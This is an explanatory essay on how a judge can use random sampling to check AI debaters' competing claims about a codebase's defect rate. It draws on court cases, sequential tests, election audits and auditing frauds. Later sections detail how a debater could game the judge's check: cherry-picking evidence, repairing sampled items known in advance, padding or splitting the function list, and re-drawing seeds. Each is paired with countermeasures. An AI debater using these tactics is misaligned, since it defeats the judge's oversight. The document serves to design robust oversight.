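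Cote ruled for the FHFA in May 2015. According to Orrick's *Nomura Found Liable in RMBS Trial* (2015), she found that 45% to 59% of the sampled loans were materially defective because they departed from the lenders' guidelines, and that 27% had inflated appraisals. In *Federal Housing Finance Agency v. Nomura Holding America, Inc*, Cote (2015) called the magnitude of falsity "enormous" even when "conservatively measured". The judgment was about $806 million, and the appeals court upheld it in *Federal Housing Finance Agency v. Nomura Holding America, Inc* (2017).

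The defect rate was so high that the sample did not need to be precise. If 45 of 100 sampled loans are defective, the 95% confidence interval for the pool's defect rate is about 35% to 55%. If the defendants had overturned 20 of those 45 findings, a quarter of the sample would still have been defective. A and B are arguing over much smaller differences, so a few reversals could decide their debate.

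Before selling the securities, Nomura had itself checked a much larger share of the loans, 25% to 30% according to emptywheel's *Lessons From The FCIC Final Report In FHFA v. Nomura*, a blog post on the opinion. But Nomura had not picked those loans at random, so nobody could extend the results to the rest of the pool. The reviews also relied on information from the companies that had made the loans, which added nonsampling risk.

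### When a sample can replace individual proof

The FHFA had to prove that the documents misdescribed the pools, and a sample is well suited to a question about a whole pool. Courts are stricter about sampling when the legal question is whether a particular person was wronged.

In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million current and former female employees sought to sue Wal-Mart together over pay and promotion. A lower court had been willing to have a sample of their claims decided, then apply the success rate and average back pay to everyone else. The Supreme Court rejected this "Trial by Formula" because Wal-Mart was entitled to defend itself against each individual claim. The employees had also submitted about 120 personal accounts of discrimination, or one for every 12,500 women, which the majority considered far too few to show that the whole company discriminated.

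The Court accepted a sample five years later in *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016). Workers at a pork plant in Iowa wanted pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had not recorded that time, so the workers' expert analysed 744 video observations and calculated averages of 18 minutes a day in some departments and just over 21 in another. The Court allowed the workers to use these averages because each could have used the same evidence in a separate lawsuit. The workers did similar jobs in the same plant, and the gap in the records was Tyson's fault. The women in the Wal-Mart case worked under many different managers, so one woman's experience would have proved little about another's.

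The two rulings don't prevent a judge from using a sample to decide whether at most 5% of the functions are defective, because that claim is about the codebase as a whole. They do suggest that if B wins, the judge has grounds to reject the codebase but not to blame the author of any function outside the sample. Medicare extrapolation stays within this limit because one provider received all the payments and owes a single total, so the contractor doesn't need to know which of the unsampled claims were wrong.

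### Which objections succeed

The table groups objections to a sample by the part of the procedure they challenge and applies each kind to the codebase. Its last column is a judgement based on CMS's rules and the court cases.

| Target | What A might argue | Prospects |
|---|---|---|
| Population list | The list includes 3,000 functions from a different program | Good, if removing them could change the result |
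| Selection | Nobody can reproduce the random draw | Good, unless the judge kept full records |
| Size | 200 functions are only 0.5% of the codebase | Poor |
| Rulings on single units | Three of the functions counted as defective are sound | Good, but A must win each one separately |
| Projection | The judge used the wrong formula to get from the sample to the codebase | Good, though the remedy may only be a new calculation |

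**Population list.** CMS requires contractors to keep an electronic copy of the population list, with enough detail for someone else to rebuild it. Contractors may leave out claims that someone has already reviewed and claims on which Medicare paid nothing. A provider might reasonably object to the second exclusion, because it removes claims that Medicare wrongly refused to pay, which would have reduced the overpayment total. But the rules expressly permit the exclusion, so the provider would have to show that the contractor applied them wrongly.

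Contractors must record the seed and the software they used to draw the sample. The seed is the starting number that lets a computer reproduce the same random selection. Without these records, nobody can confirm that the contractor didn't draw several samples and keep the one least favorable to the provider. To overturn a sample, though, the provider must show an error in the method that affects the amount owed, and a broken rule in the manual is not enough. In the mortgage cases, the banks challenged the selection method before the FHFA had re-underwritten the sampled loans. That timing is a good model for debate, because A and B can judge a method more honestly when neither knows what result it will produce.

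CMS sets no minimum sample size and treats a bare complaint that the sample is too small as "without merit". This is reasonable when the contractor demands the lower limit of the confidence interval, because a smaller sample usually lowers the demand. The complaint is stronger under the RADV instructions of August 2026, where the sample may contain only 35 people and the insurer owes the midpoint once the lower limit is above zero, however wide the interval is.

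If a provider wins its appeal on one or more sampled claims, the contractor must recalculate the whole estimate. In the clinic example, each sampled claim represents 100 claims, so overturning a single $500 overpayment would lower the midpoint by $50,000. This gives the clinic a strong reason to contest every claim, however small. RADV audits try to settle such disputes with repeated reviews. When a medical record doesn't support a diagnosis, a second coder reviews it, and if the two disagree, a third decides. In a January 2026 memo, CMS said that AI may help the coders, but that certified human coders will make every decision that could lead to an overpayment finding.

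Analysis Group warns that extrapolation can magnify even minor statistical errors, because it applies a small sample's results to tens of thousands of people. Any error does grow in dollars when the contractor scales it up, but it stays the same as a percentage of the total. The lower confidence limit already allows for chance error in the sample, but not for a mistake that affects every unit in the same direction. Humana alleges this second kind of error in its argument about the adjuster, since a larger sample would not correct a wrong standard of comparison.

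Winning an appeal over the method doesn't necessarily end the matter for the provider. If the ruling allows it, the contractor can correct the mistake and recalculate. It can also collect only the overpayments in the sampled claims and start a new review that excludes those claims, or collect nothing from the first sample and review the same period again with a valid method. A judge in a debate could adopt the last remedy. If A proves that the draw was faulty, the judge would discard the sample and draw another, because a faulty draw is no evidence that the codebase is sound.

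## How many items must the judge inspect?

Medicare can use a small sample because the extra uncertainty usually just lowers the repayment it demands. A debate judge has to name a winner, so the sample must be large enough to tell A's figure from B's. The required size depends mainly on how far apart the two figures are and what error rate is acceptable.

### Samples with no defects

Under the simplest rule, the judge accepts the claim only if every sampled function is sound. If a share p of the functions is defective, a random draw produces a sound function with probability 1 − p, and n draws in a row produce only sound ones with probability (1 − p)^n. The judge sets p at the tolerable rate and looks for an n that brings this probability down to the acceptable risk:

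(1 − p)^n ≤ risk

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives:

n ≥ ln(risk) / ln(1 − p)

For a 5% rate and a 5% risk, the formula gives −2.996 / −0.0513, or 58.4. The judge rounds up to 59, the same number some audit firms use. The table applies the formula to other rates at 95% confidence and assumes each function takes 15 minutes to inspect.

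| Defect rate to rule out | Defective functions in 40,000 | Sound functions needed, with no defects | Judge's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,000 | 29 | 7 hours |
| 5% | 2,000 | 59 | 15 hours |
| 1% | 400 | 299 | 75 hours |
| 0.1% | 40 | 2,995 | 749 hours |

For small rates, the number of items the judge must inspect is close to 3 divided by the rate, so ruling out a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many inspections.

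The formula assumes that the judge puts each item back before drawing the next. *Graph-Based Audits for Meek Single Transferable Vote Elections* (2026) gives the exact version for sampling without replacement. If K of N items are defective, the chance that n draws find none of them is the product of the terms 1 − K/(N − j) for j from 0 to n − 1. When n is much smaller than N, every term is close to 1 − K/N, so for a given n only the proportion K/N matters.

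The size of the codebase hardly affects how many functions the judge must inspect. To rule out a 5% defect rate, the judge needs 45 sound functions from a codebase of 100, 55 from one of 400, and 59 from one of 40,000 or even 40 million. In the codebase of 100, each sound function the judge sets aside noticeably raises the share of defective ones among the rest, but in a large codebase that share hardly changes. The last row of the table is a partial exception because 2,995 functions are more than 7% of the codebase. The exact number there is 2,885.

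### Choosing between two stated rates

A rule that allows no defects is very hard on A. A fairer rule has to allow some defects and use a larger sample. Suppose a codebase with 5% defective functions should pass at most 5% of the time, and one with 2% should pass at least 95% of the time. The judge then needs to inspect about 390 functions and can pass the codebase if no more than 12 of them are defective.

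A debate can require fewer inspections because A has claimed a defect rate of 2% and B has claimed 8%. If one of them is right, the judge only has to tell those two rates apart, and a sample of 129 functions is enough. A wins if 5 or fewer are defective, and B wins otherwise. Whichever debater is right will win at least 95% of the time.

With a fixed sample, though, the judge must inspect all 129 functions even if 6 of the first 20 are defective. The statistician Abraham Wald published a test that avoids this waste, as Wald (1945) set out in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. For A and B, it works as follows:

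1. The judge starts with a score of 1.
2. The judge draws a function at random and inspects it. A defective function is four times as likely under B's figure as under A's (8% against 2%), so it multiplies the score by 4. A sound function multiplies the score by 0.92/0.98, or about 0.939.
3. If the score reaches 19, B wins. If it falls to 1/19, A wins. Otherwise the judge draws another function.

The score is a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the results so far would be if B were right than if A were right. The limit of 19 is the intended chance that B wins when B is right (95%) divided by the intended chance that B wins when A is right (5%). A wins if the first 47 functions are all sound, but each defective function adds about 22 to the number of sound ones A needs. B wins if 3 of the first 22 functions are defective.

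Wald's method also gives the average number of functions the judge must inspect. The calculation uses the logarithm of the score, which starts at 0, and the test ends when it reaches about 2.944 or −2.944. If B is right, the logarithm rises by an average of 0.08 × 1.386 − 0.92 × 0.0632, or 0.0528, per function. B wins 95% of the time and A wins 5%, so the average finishing point is 0.9 × 2.944, or 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.0528 gives an average of about 50 functions. If A is right, the logarithm falls by an average of 0.0342 per function, and the test takes an average of about 78 functions.

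These figures are slightly too low because they assume that the score stops exactly at a limit, when one defective function can carry it well past 19. Allowing for this raises the averages to about 59 if B is right and 81 if A is right, still far below 129. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever debater is right.

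The saving depends on one debater being right, or on the true rate lying outside the range between their figures. If the true rate is 6%, the codebase is over the limit but would still pass the 129-function test about 21% of the time. Wald's test has the same weakness. Its score tends to move towards B when the true rate is above about 4.4%, so A would often lose at a true rate of 4.7%, even though the claim is correct.

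That crossover point also gives the debaters some reason not to exaggerate. If B claimed 12% instead of 8%, the crossover would rise to about 5.7%, and B would often lose if the true rate was just over 5%. If A claimed 1% instead of 2%, the crossover would fall to about 3.4%, making A more likely to lose.

### The cost of a small gap

If the tolerable rate is 2.5%, A says 2% and B says 3%, a defective function multiplies the score by only 1.5, and a sound one by about 0.99. With the same 5% chance of error each way, Wald's formula gives an average of about 1,200 functions to inspect if B is right and 1,360 if A is right. The judge would need 300 to 340 hours, compared with 15 to 20 hours when B says 8%.

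The gap between the debaters is one sixth as wide, but the judge must inspect roughly 20 times as many functions. Chance error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many functions. By that rule alone, a gap one sixth as wide would take 36 times as many. The increase is smaller here because results vary less between samples when defects are rarer.

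Close disputes therefore take many inspections to settle, even though they may matter least. A debate's rules could set a minimum gap between the two figures. If the gap were smaller than that, the judge would not sample and one side would win by default.

### Stopping when the result looks good

A judge using an ordinary fixed-sample test can't simply stop when the evidence seems strong enough. Each of the following rules, used alone, would pass a codebase with 5% defective functions no more than 5% of the time:

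- no defects in 59 functions
- at most 1 in 93
- at most 2 in 124
- at most 3 in 153
- at most 4 in 181

A judge who keeps drawing functions and accepts the claim as soon as the results satisfy any of these rules will pass such a codebase about 12% of the time, because A has five chances to pass by luck instead of one. Further checks would raise that risk, so A would have an incentive to ask for a few more functions after each near miss.

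Wald's test doesn't have this problem. If A is right, the score is multiplied by 4 with probability 2% and by 0.939 with probability 98%, so the average multiplier is exactly 1. The score therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. According to Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20, however long the game lasts.

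A confidence sequence uses the same idea to give bounds that are valid at every point in the audit. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) builds one from imaginary bets. Each possible defect rate has its own gambler, who starts with $1 and bets against that rate at odds that would be fair if the rate were correct. When a gambler reaches $20, the judge rules out that rate. The gambler betting against the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, so there is at least a 95% chance that the judge never rules out the true rate. Because this guarantee covers the whole audit, the judge can check the bounds after inspecting each function and stop at any time.

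The judge can use this method to test the 5% limit without assuming that either debater's figure is correct. To win, A needs the judge to rule out every rate of 5% or more. With bets designed for a true rate of 2%, this takes 97 functions if all of them are sound, and about 250 on average if the true rate is 2%. B needs the judge to rule out every rate of 5% or less, which takes roughly 400 functions on average if the true rate is 8%. If the true rate is very close to 5%, the judge might have to inspect a large part of the codebase, so the rules would need a maximum sample size and a default winner.

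### Election audits

Risk-limiting election audits are the most developed use of these methods on a contested count. *Risk-Limiting Audits for Parliamentary Majorities* (Freestone, Leung and Vukcevic, 2026) describes a procedure in which officials draw ballots at random until the evidence confirms the reported outcome or the audit escalates to a full hand count. If the reported outcome is wrong, the chance that the audit confirms it is at most the risk limit, which is set beforehand.

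By 2023, about 15 American states required or authorised risk-limiting audits (Ek, Stark and colleagues, 2023, *Adaptively Weighted Audits of Instant-Runoff Voting Elections*). The risk limit is 3% in Colorado, 5% in Georgia and 10% in Virginia (Fuller, Pai and Russell, 2024, *The Decisive Power of Indecision*). After Georgia's primary runoff in June 2026, officials across all 159 counties counted 401 batches of ballots by hand. The hand and machine counts agreed by over 99.99%, according to the Georgia Secretary of State's *Raffensperger Announces Primary Runoff Risk Limiting Audit Confirms Accurate Vote Count* (2026).

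Election officials begin an audit by assuming that the reported winner lost, and they accept the result without a full count only if the sample refutes that assumption. Ek and colleagues work this out for instant-runoff voting, in which voters rank the candidates and the one with the fewest votes is eliminated in each round. With four candidates, 18 of the 24 possible elimination orders would elect someone other than the reported winner, and the audit has to refute all 18.

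A has the same burden in the codebase debate as a candidate in an election audit. But a candidate who really won can't lose because of an unlucky sample, since the worst outcome is a full count that confirms the victory. The judge can't give A this protection without inspecting all 40,000 functions.

An audit must inspect more ballots as the winning margin shrinks. In ballot polling, where officials look only at randomly chosen ballots, halving the margin requires about four times as many. Fuller and colleagues write that polling typically takes over 10,000 ballots when the candidates are 2 percentage points apart, and 50,000 when they are 1 point apart. These numbers are much higher than for the codebase partly because random samples vary most when the true share is close to one half.

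Ballot comparison needs a smaller sample, but officials must have the voting machine's record of each ballot. They choose records at random, find the matching paper ballots and look for differences. One wrong record can change the gap between two candidates by two votes, so if the reported winner led by 1 percentage point but did not actually win, at least 0.5% of the records must be wrong. At a 5% risk limit, the formula for samples with no defects then gives 598 matching ballots. Real audits find some innocent mismatches, and Fuller and colleagues calculate that allowing for them raises the sample to 1,220. Halving the margin only doubles the number of ballots to inspect. For the codebase, the equivalent record would be a debater's verdict on every function, fixed before the sample is drawn.

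Besides drawing and reading ballots, officials need a population list, which in an election is a count of the ballots in each batch. If the errors in that list are about as large as the winning margin, they can invalidate the audit, so officials often have to count every batch by hand. Fuller, Harrison and Russell (2026), in *Sublinear Risk-Limiting Audits from Direct Ballot Selection and Statistical Ballot Manifests*, estimate that this counting takes 95% to 99% of the total audit time in large states at moderate margins. "Sublinear" means that the work grows more slowly than the number of ballots.

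One proposal is to replace the full count with rough but trustworthy estimates, such as the weight of each stack, and use these to check the machine's more exact batch sizes. Officials would then count a random selection of batches by hand. For a California election with a 3-point margin, the proposal's model predicts that this would cut the total time for a comparison audit by a factor of about 438, and for a polling audit by about 27. A program can list the functions in a codebase in seconds, so a similar shortcut would save little time there. For a novel or a plan, someone may first have to divide the text into scenes or steps, which could take longer than judging the sample.

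The 2026 paper also deals with ballots stored in random order, where finding one particular ballot can mean searching a whole batch. Officials would pick a paper ballot at random, read the identifier printed on it and look up the machine's record. For Connecticut at a 1-point margin, this takes 55% fewer ballots than the best polling methods. However, several ballots might carry the same identifier, which would leave other records with no matching ballot and no chance of being checked. Officials can detect this by looking for repeats in the sample, but the sample size needed grows with the square root of the total number of ballots. Population size therefore matters when the judge has to check that the entries on a list are distinct.

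Auditors can inspect even fewer items by testing only the claim that matters. To confirm which party won a parliamentary election, they need to verify only a majority of the seats. In simulations that included data from India's 2014 election, with 543 seats, Freestone and colleagues found that this reduced the number of ballots inspected almost a thousandfold. For A and B, the claim that matters is whether the defect rate is at most 5%. Establishing whether it was exactly 2% would take the judge far more work and lead to the same verdict.

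### Using AI predictions to choose and correct the sample

An AI system that guesses which items are wrong could further reduce the number of inspections, but its accuracy on new material may be unknown. Shekhar and colleagues address this problem for financial audits. They aim to estimate what share of a company's recorded money is misstated, using as few manual checks as possible. An AI system first scores every transaction by how badly it is predicted to be misstated.

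In one method, the auditor draws transactions with a probability proportional to the amount multiplied by the score, and so sees more of the suspicious ones. To keep this from inflating the estimate, the auditor weights each result to cancel out the extra chance of selection, so a transaction that was five times as likely to be drawn counts one fifth as much. The method works well only if the scores are known to be accurate to within a fixed percentage.

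Their other method doesn't need that assurance. The auditor draws transactions in proportion to their amounts and uses the scores only to remove predictable variation from the results. The method uses earlier checks to estimate how closely the scores match what the auditor finds, and phases the scores out if the two turn out to be unrelated. Poor scores reduce the number of checks saved, but the confidence sequence remains valid whatever the scores are.

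Shekhar and colleagues tested the methods on simulated accounts and on a set of house sales with artificial errors. Better predictions reduced the number of checks further, which they show in graphs without giving an overall percentage. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) compared methods on 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya, estimating the share of wrong species labels to within 2 percentage points at about 95% confidence. An older confidence sequence with purely random selection needed a median of 4,021 checks. The method from Shekhar and colleagues that adjusts how much it relies on the predictions needed 2,016, about half as many. But the method that uses the predictions to select records usually failed to reach the target within 5,000 checks, so relying on predictions of unknown quality can require more checks than selecting at random.

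Lin and colleagues' own method, ATLAS, needed only 603 checks. It predicts corrections from those the experts have already made and assigns more checks to large groups of records where the predictions are uncertain. They also ran ATLAS with random selection to show how much this targeting contributes. The table gives the median number of checks on four datasets.

| Dataset | Random selection | Steered selection | Saving |
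|---|---|---|---|
| Kenyan wildlife records | 814 | 603 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10N (images) | 980 | 790 | 19% |
| ReImageNet (images) | 1,539 | 1,394 | 9% |
| CleanCoNLL (names in text) | 293 | 281 | 4% |

On the Kenyan records, most of the improvement over 4,021 came from better bounds and from using predictions to correct the estimate, not from choosing which records to check. Choosing what to check helps most when errors are concentrated in some groups, so it would save the judge very few inspections if defects were spread evenly through the codebase.

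A related approach, prediction-powered inference, uses a model's predictions for every item and corrects them with a small set of human labels. Suppose an AI model flags 1,200 of the 40,000 functions, or 3%, as defective. The judge inspects a random 400 and finds 6 defects that the model missed and 2 false alarms. The model undercounted by a net 4 functions in 400, or 1 percentage point, so the corrected estimate is 4%. Only the 8 disagreements add uncertainty, so the judge needs about half as many inspections as a plain count would need for the same precision. If the model and the judge had disagreed on 40 functions, this simple correction would have been less precise than a plain count.

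*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) combines this kind of correction with steered selection and bounds that allow the auditor to stop at any time. The method uses large language models to predict human judgments and sends people the items whose judgments are hardest to predict. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from different chatbots, it needed about 870 human labels to narrow the interval to 10 percentage points, while the strongest competing method needed about 1,100.

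In the codebase debate, even B could supply the predictions. Bad predictions would take more of the judge's time but would not bias the result, as long as every function had some chance of being selected and the judge applied the correct weights.

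## What if a debater can influence which items the judge sees?

The judge can use a sample of 129 functions to distinguish A's figure from B's only if neither debater can influence which functions are sampled. Both have a reason to try, because a dozen well-chosen functions could decide the debate.

### When the debaters choose the evidence

In the most open format, each debater shows the judge whatever it likes. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simple model of this, called feature debate. A long list of facts, or features, describes the world completely, and the judge asks a question whose answer depends on some of them. Both debaters know every feature. Each gives an answer, and they then take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. The model leaves out lies, because the opponent could point one out and the judge could check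 it. At the end the judge forms a best estimate, and the debater whose answer is closer to it wins. The judge draws the correct conclusion from each feature, except that it ignores the fact that a debater picked it.

Kovařík and Carey prove that such a debate leads to the truth if the answer depends on at most N features, because either debater can then reveal all of them, whatever the opponent reveals (Proposition 9). With N + 1 relevant features, one more than a debater can reveal, the winning answer can be wrong by 1 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the worst case, and by one half on average (Proposition 10).

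One of their examples is an "unfair question." Suppose the judge asks whether ten particular functions all work, and they do. The honest debater has to show all ten, while the opponent can use its turns to show irrelevant functions. If each debater has nine turns, the judge never sees the tenth function and has to rely on its prior belief about whether that function works. A judge who initially thought that only 1% of functions work would still give the true answer a 1% chance after seeing nine working ones.

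The claim that at most 5% of the functions are defective depends on all 40,000 of them, so Proposition 9 would protect it only if each debater had 40,000 turns. In a shorter debate, B can show 50 real defects whether the rate is 2% or 8%, so a judge who kept this in mind would learn nothing about the rate from those defects.

The judge in the model would treat them as a random sample. As in Wald's test, each defective function would multiply the odds in B's favour by 4, and each sound one would multiply them by 0.939. After 50 turns each, B's defects would have multiplied the odds by about 10^30, while A's sound functions would have divided them by about 24. The judge would be practically certain that B was right even if the true rate was 2%.

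Kovařík and Carey analyse debates like this, in which every item is a separate piece of evidence. The log odds add up, and the judge's error equals the difference between the evidence each side had no time to show. In a codebase with 2% defective functions, the evidence as a whole strongly favours A, but A's evidence is spread thinly over 39,200 sound functions, while B's is concentrated in 800 defects. A would have to show about 17,550 sound functions to cancel out all 800 defects.

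The paper suggests that a debate may be failing if its outcome changes a lot when the debaters speak in the opposite order. This warning sign would not help here, because the order makes no difference when each item is separate evidence. The judge could run the debate both ways and be wrong by the same amount each time.

A debater can also use its choices to waste the opponent's turns. Kovařík and Carey describe evidence that looks decisive until the other side reveals several more facts to explain it. For example, B might show a function that lacks a safety check. A would then need three turns to show the other functions that perform the check before calling the first one.

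Kovařík and Carey present feature debate as a toy model, and a real judge would probably be suspicious of 50 hand-picked defects. A suspicious judge wouldn't overrate them, but still wouldn't know the defect rate. To work out the rate, the judge has to know how likely each function was to be shown, and the easiest way to know this is to draw the functions at random.

### Advance knowledge of the sample

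Random selection also fails if A learns in advance which functions the judge will inspect. If B is right, a sample of 200 will contain about 16 defective functions, and the judge will accept the claim if the sample contains no more than 4. A could pass by repairing about 12 functions in the sample, while bringing the whole codebase's defect rate down to 5% would take 1,200 repairs.

Phar-Mor, an American chain of 300 discount drugstores, hid its losses for years by recording stock that didn't exist. *Ghost Goods* (Journal of Accountancy, 2001) reports that Phar-Mor's auditors observed the stock count in only four stores and told the company months in advance which four. Executives filled those stores with goods and assigned the false stock to the other 296. The American Bankruptcy Institute also reports the advance notice. The fraud caused losses of at least half a billion dollars. In *Edward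 J. DeBartolo Corp. v. Coopers & Lybrand* (1996), a federal judge in western Pennsylvania found sufficient evidence that the auditors had been reckless and would have discovered the fraud if they had followed the usual auditing standards.

The advance notice weakened the audit more than the very small sample of four stores out of 300. If the auditors had picked four stores at random and arrived unannounced, they would have had a 94% chance of visiting at least one with false stock, even if only half the stores had any.

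The Journal of Accountancy describes a related trick that works without advance notice. Employees follow the auditor around the warehouse, note which items the auditor counts, and later add imaginary stock to the others. Whoever freezes an artifact before a draw therefore has to freeze all of it, including the parts not drawn.

Auditors have exploited advance knowledge too. The PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it inspected in 2013. To improve its results, KPMG hired a PCAOB official, who brought confidential inspection plans. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, described how KPMG used the plans in *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), and KPMG admitted the facts.

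In March 2016, an inspections leader at the PCAOB called a former colleague at KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients whose audits the regulator planned to inspect. KPMG had already issued its reports on these clients, but the rules gave it 45 days to assemble the final files. Staff from its national office reviewed the files on seven banks and proposed changes for the audit teams to make. They hid the reason by claiming to be doing routine work on all 35 banks in a monitoring programme.

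In that year's inspections, the PCAOB did not criticize how KPMG had audited the banks' general allowances for bad loans, an area where its audits had been weak for years. The PCAOB even picked out two of the audits as examples of especially good work. After KPMG reported the leak, the PCAOB inspected its audits of ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in this area in six. The inspectors may have looked harder the second time, but the contrast suggests that the original results were a poor guide to KPMG's other audits.

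KPMG had also obtained the inspection list in 2015. By then it had locked all but two of the files, and it appears to have changed none of them. But KPMG could still use the list to tell some of the partners in charge why the regulator had chosen their audits and to help them prepare their answers. In a debate, freezing the code would stop A from repairing the sampled functions, but if A knew the sample early, it could still prepare a persuasive defence of each one. The judge should therefore freeze the code first and draw the sample only when ready to inspect it.

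KPMG now locks its electronic files within two business days of issuing a report. It paid a $50 million penalty, which also covered cheating on internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The criminal cases against six individuals collapsed, mainly because a court had ruled in another case that confidential regulatory information is not "property" under the wire fraud law. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024) reported the last decision in these cases. The ruling did not affect the facts that KPMG had admitted.

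The firm had also paid a consultant to predict which audits the PCAOB would choose, and it gave the consultant the regulator's confidential selection criteria to improve the predictions. The PCAOB typically selects audits through internal analysis, so anyone who learns the criteria can anticipate many of its choices. Random selection would prevent this kind of prediction because it doesn't use such criteria.

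### Why judges shouldn't pick by hand

A judge who picks functions by hand, as auditors do in haphazard selection, may follow a pattern without knowing it. Some audit firms require a larger sample to compensate.

Hall, Herron and colleagues, in *The effectiveness of increasing sample size*, tested some experts' advice to make up for the bias by taking a larger sample. They asked 142 accounting students to pick items haphazardly from two simulated populations, one of inventory bins and one of vouchers. The size and location of the items influenced the students' choices, and larger samples made no material difference, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Haphazard Sampling and Selection Bias* (2001). Practising auditors might do better than students, but nothing in the results suggests that inexperience caused the bias.

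Later research found the same problem when people pick from lists. *Haphazard Sampling* (2013) summarises three experiments in which haphazard samples differed from random ones in several ways. Its explanation is that auditors try to save effort and make their samples look varied, and that an entry's appearance affects whether they pick it.

In an ordinary audit, this kind of bias may do little harm, because errors may be no more common among the items that auditors avoid. But a debater who knows which items the judge tends to avoid can arrange for errors to be more common among them. Suppose 4,000 of the 40,000 functions are long, and the judge is a quarter as likely to pick a long function as a short one. If A has arranged the code so that 2,400 of the 3,200 defects are in long functions, the judge's samples will show an average defect rate of about 3.8% instead of 8%.

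### Changing the list, the units or the definition

A debater who can't influence the draw may still be able to change the set of items the judge draws from. The table shows how A could bring B's 8% below the tolerable rate without fixing any functions.

| What A does | Defective functions | All functions | Defect rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,200 | 40,000 | 8.0% |
| Leaves 1,500 defective functions off the list | 1,700 | 38,500 | 4.4% |
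| Adds 30,000 one-line functions that work | 3,200 | 70,000 | 4.6% |
| Splits every sound function into two | 3,200 | 76,800 | 4.2% |
| Merges the defective functions in pairs | 1,600 | 38,400 | 4.2% |
| Persuades the judge to call half the defects matters of style | 1,600 | 40,000 | 4.0% |

B could use the same methods to inflate the rate. If the true rate is 2%, merging the sound functions in threes would make it appear to be 5.8%. Even a perfectly random sample would support each of these false rates, because it only estimates the rate for the list and definition that the judge was given.

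**Missing functions.** The judge should make the list with a program that reads the codebase, and let both debaters check it before the draw. B has a strong incentive to look for omissions and can prove one by pointing to a function that isn't on the list. If the judge knows roughly how many functions there should be but can't find them all, the missing ones should count as defective, just as a payment with missing paperwork counts as a deviation in an audit. For example, if an independent count gives 40,000 functions but A's list has only 39,000, the judge would still draw numbers from 1 to 40,000 and record a defect for each number above 39,000. In a sample of 200, this would add 5 defects on average, which is one more than the rule allows.

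Splitting and merging functions is hard to police afterwards because programmers often do both for good reasons. The judge can avoid the problem by using a version of the code from before either debater knew how the units would be counted. Counting lines instead of functions would also make splitting pointless, but it would test a claim about lines rather than functions. In a novel or a plan, where the divisions are less obvious, the debaters would have to agree on a numbered list of scenes or steps.

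**Changing the definition.** A written definition of "defective" won't cover every case. Before the draw, the judge could test it on 20 practice functions that won't be in the sample, have A and B argue over the unclear ones, and add the rulings to the definition. The debaters would then argue about each rule without knowing which sampled functions it would affect. Any exception that A proposed after the draw would be aimed at particular defects the judge had already found.

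Both debaters need proof that nobody has since changed the codebase, the list or the definition. A can provide it by publishing a cryptographic hash of all three. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one character gives a different hash, and with a modern hash function nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The judge can recalculate the hash at any time to check that the files are unchanged.

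A must publish the hash before anyone knows the random numbers. If A knew that the draw would select entries 17, 204 and 31,650, it could put sound functions in those positions without changing any code. The judge could then learn nothing about overall quality from the sample, even though the list was complete and the numbers were random.

### A random number that neither side controls

Whoever runs the draw can also repeat it in private until the result is convenient. At a true defect rate of 8%, a sample that passes is very rare, but a computer can try thousands of samples in seconds. A debater who already knows which functions are defective could check each sample without inspecting anything. Medicare's contractors must record the seed, which lets others reproduce the final draw but doesn't show how many other seeds someone tried first.

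If A and B both trust the judge, the judge can simply generate the seed. Otherwise, they can create one together:

1. A and B each generate a random number between 0 and 1 and keep it secret.
2. Each commits to its number by publishing a hash of the number followed by a long string of random characters. The extra characters prevent the opponent from discovering the number by hashing every possibility.
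3. When both hashes are public, A and B reveal their numbers and characters, and the judge checks them against the hashes.
4. The judge adds the two numbers and drops any whole part. This is called addition modulo 1.

If A's number is 0.62 and B's is 0.85, the sum is 1.47, and dropping the whole number leaves 0.47. Multiplying 0.47 by 40,000 would select function 18,800. In practice, A and B would use much longer numbers, and a computer would use the result as a seed to draw all 200 functions. With only two decimal places, there would be 100 possible samples, and a debater could study them all while preparing the list.

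The result is fair if at least one debater picks at random, because it is then uniform, meaning equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. Suppose A picks at random and the numbers from 0 to 1 are arranged around a circle. Adding B's number moves A's point some distance around the circle. A's point was equally likely to be anywhere before the move, so it still is afterward, whatever distance B chose. The same argument works with the roles reversed. If both cheat, there is no such guarantee, but they want opposite results and have little reason to cooperate.

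The argument also requires that neither debater knows the other's number when choosing. If A announced 0.62, B could get any result it wanted, such as 0.47 by choosing 0.85. Commitments prevent this, but if A reveals first, B can work out the sample before revealing its own number, and may then claim to have lost the number. At a true rate of 2%, B normally has about a 37% chance of winning under the rule that allows 4 defects in 200. If the judge responded to the lost number by starting again, B could reject one sample, which would raise its chance to 60%. A debater who fails to reveal its number should therefore lose the debate.

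*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) uses the same sum in a debate protocol, but gets the two numbers from separate copies of the debaters that cannot communicate, so it needs no hashes. In either version, AI debaters should use a proper random number generator, because if A asks a language model to pick a number and B is a copy of the same model, B may be able to guess it.

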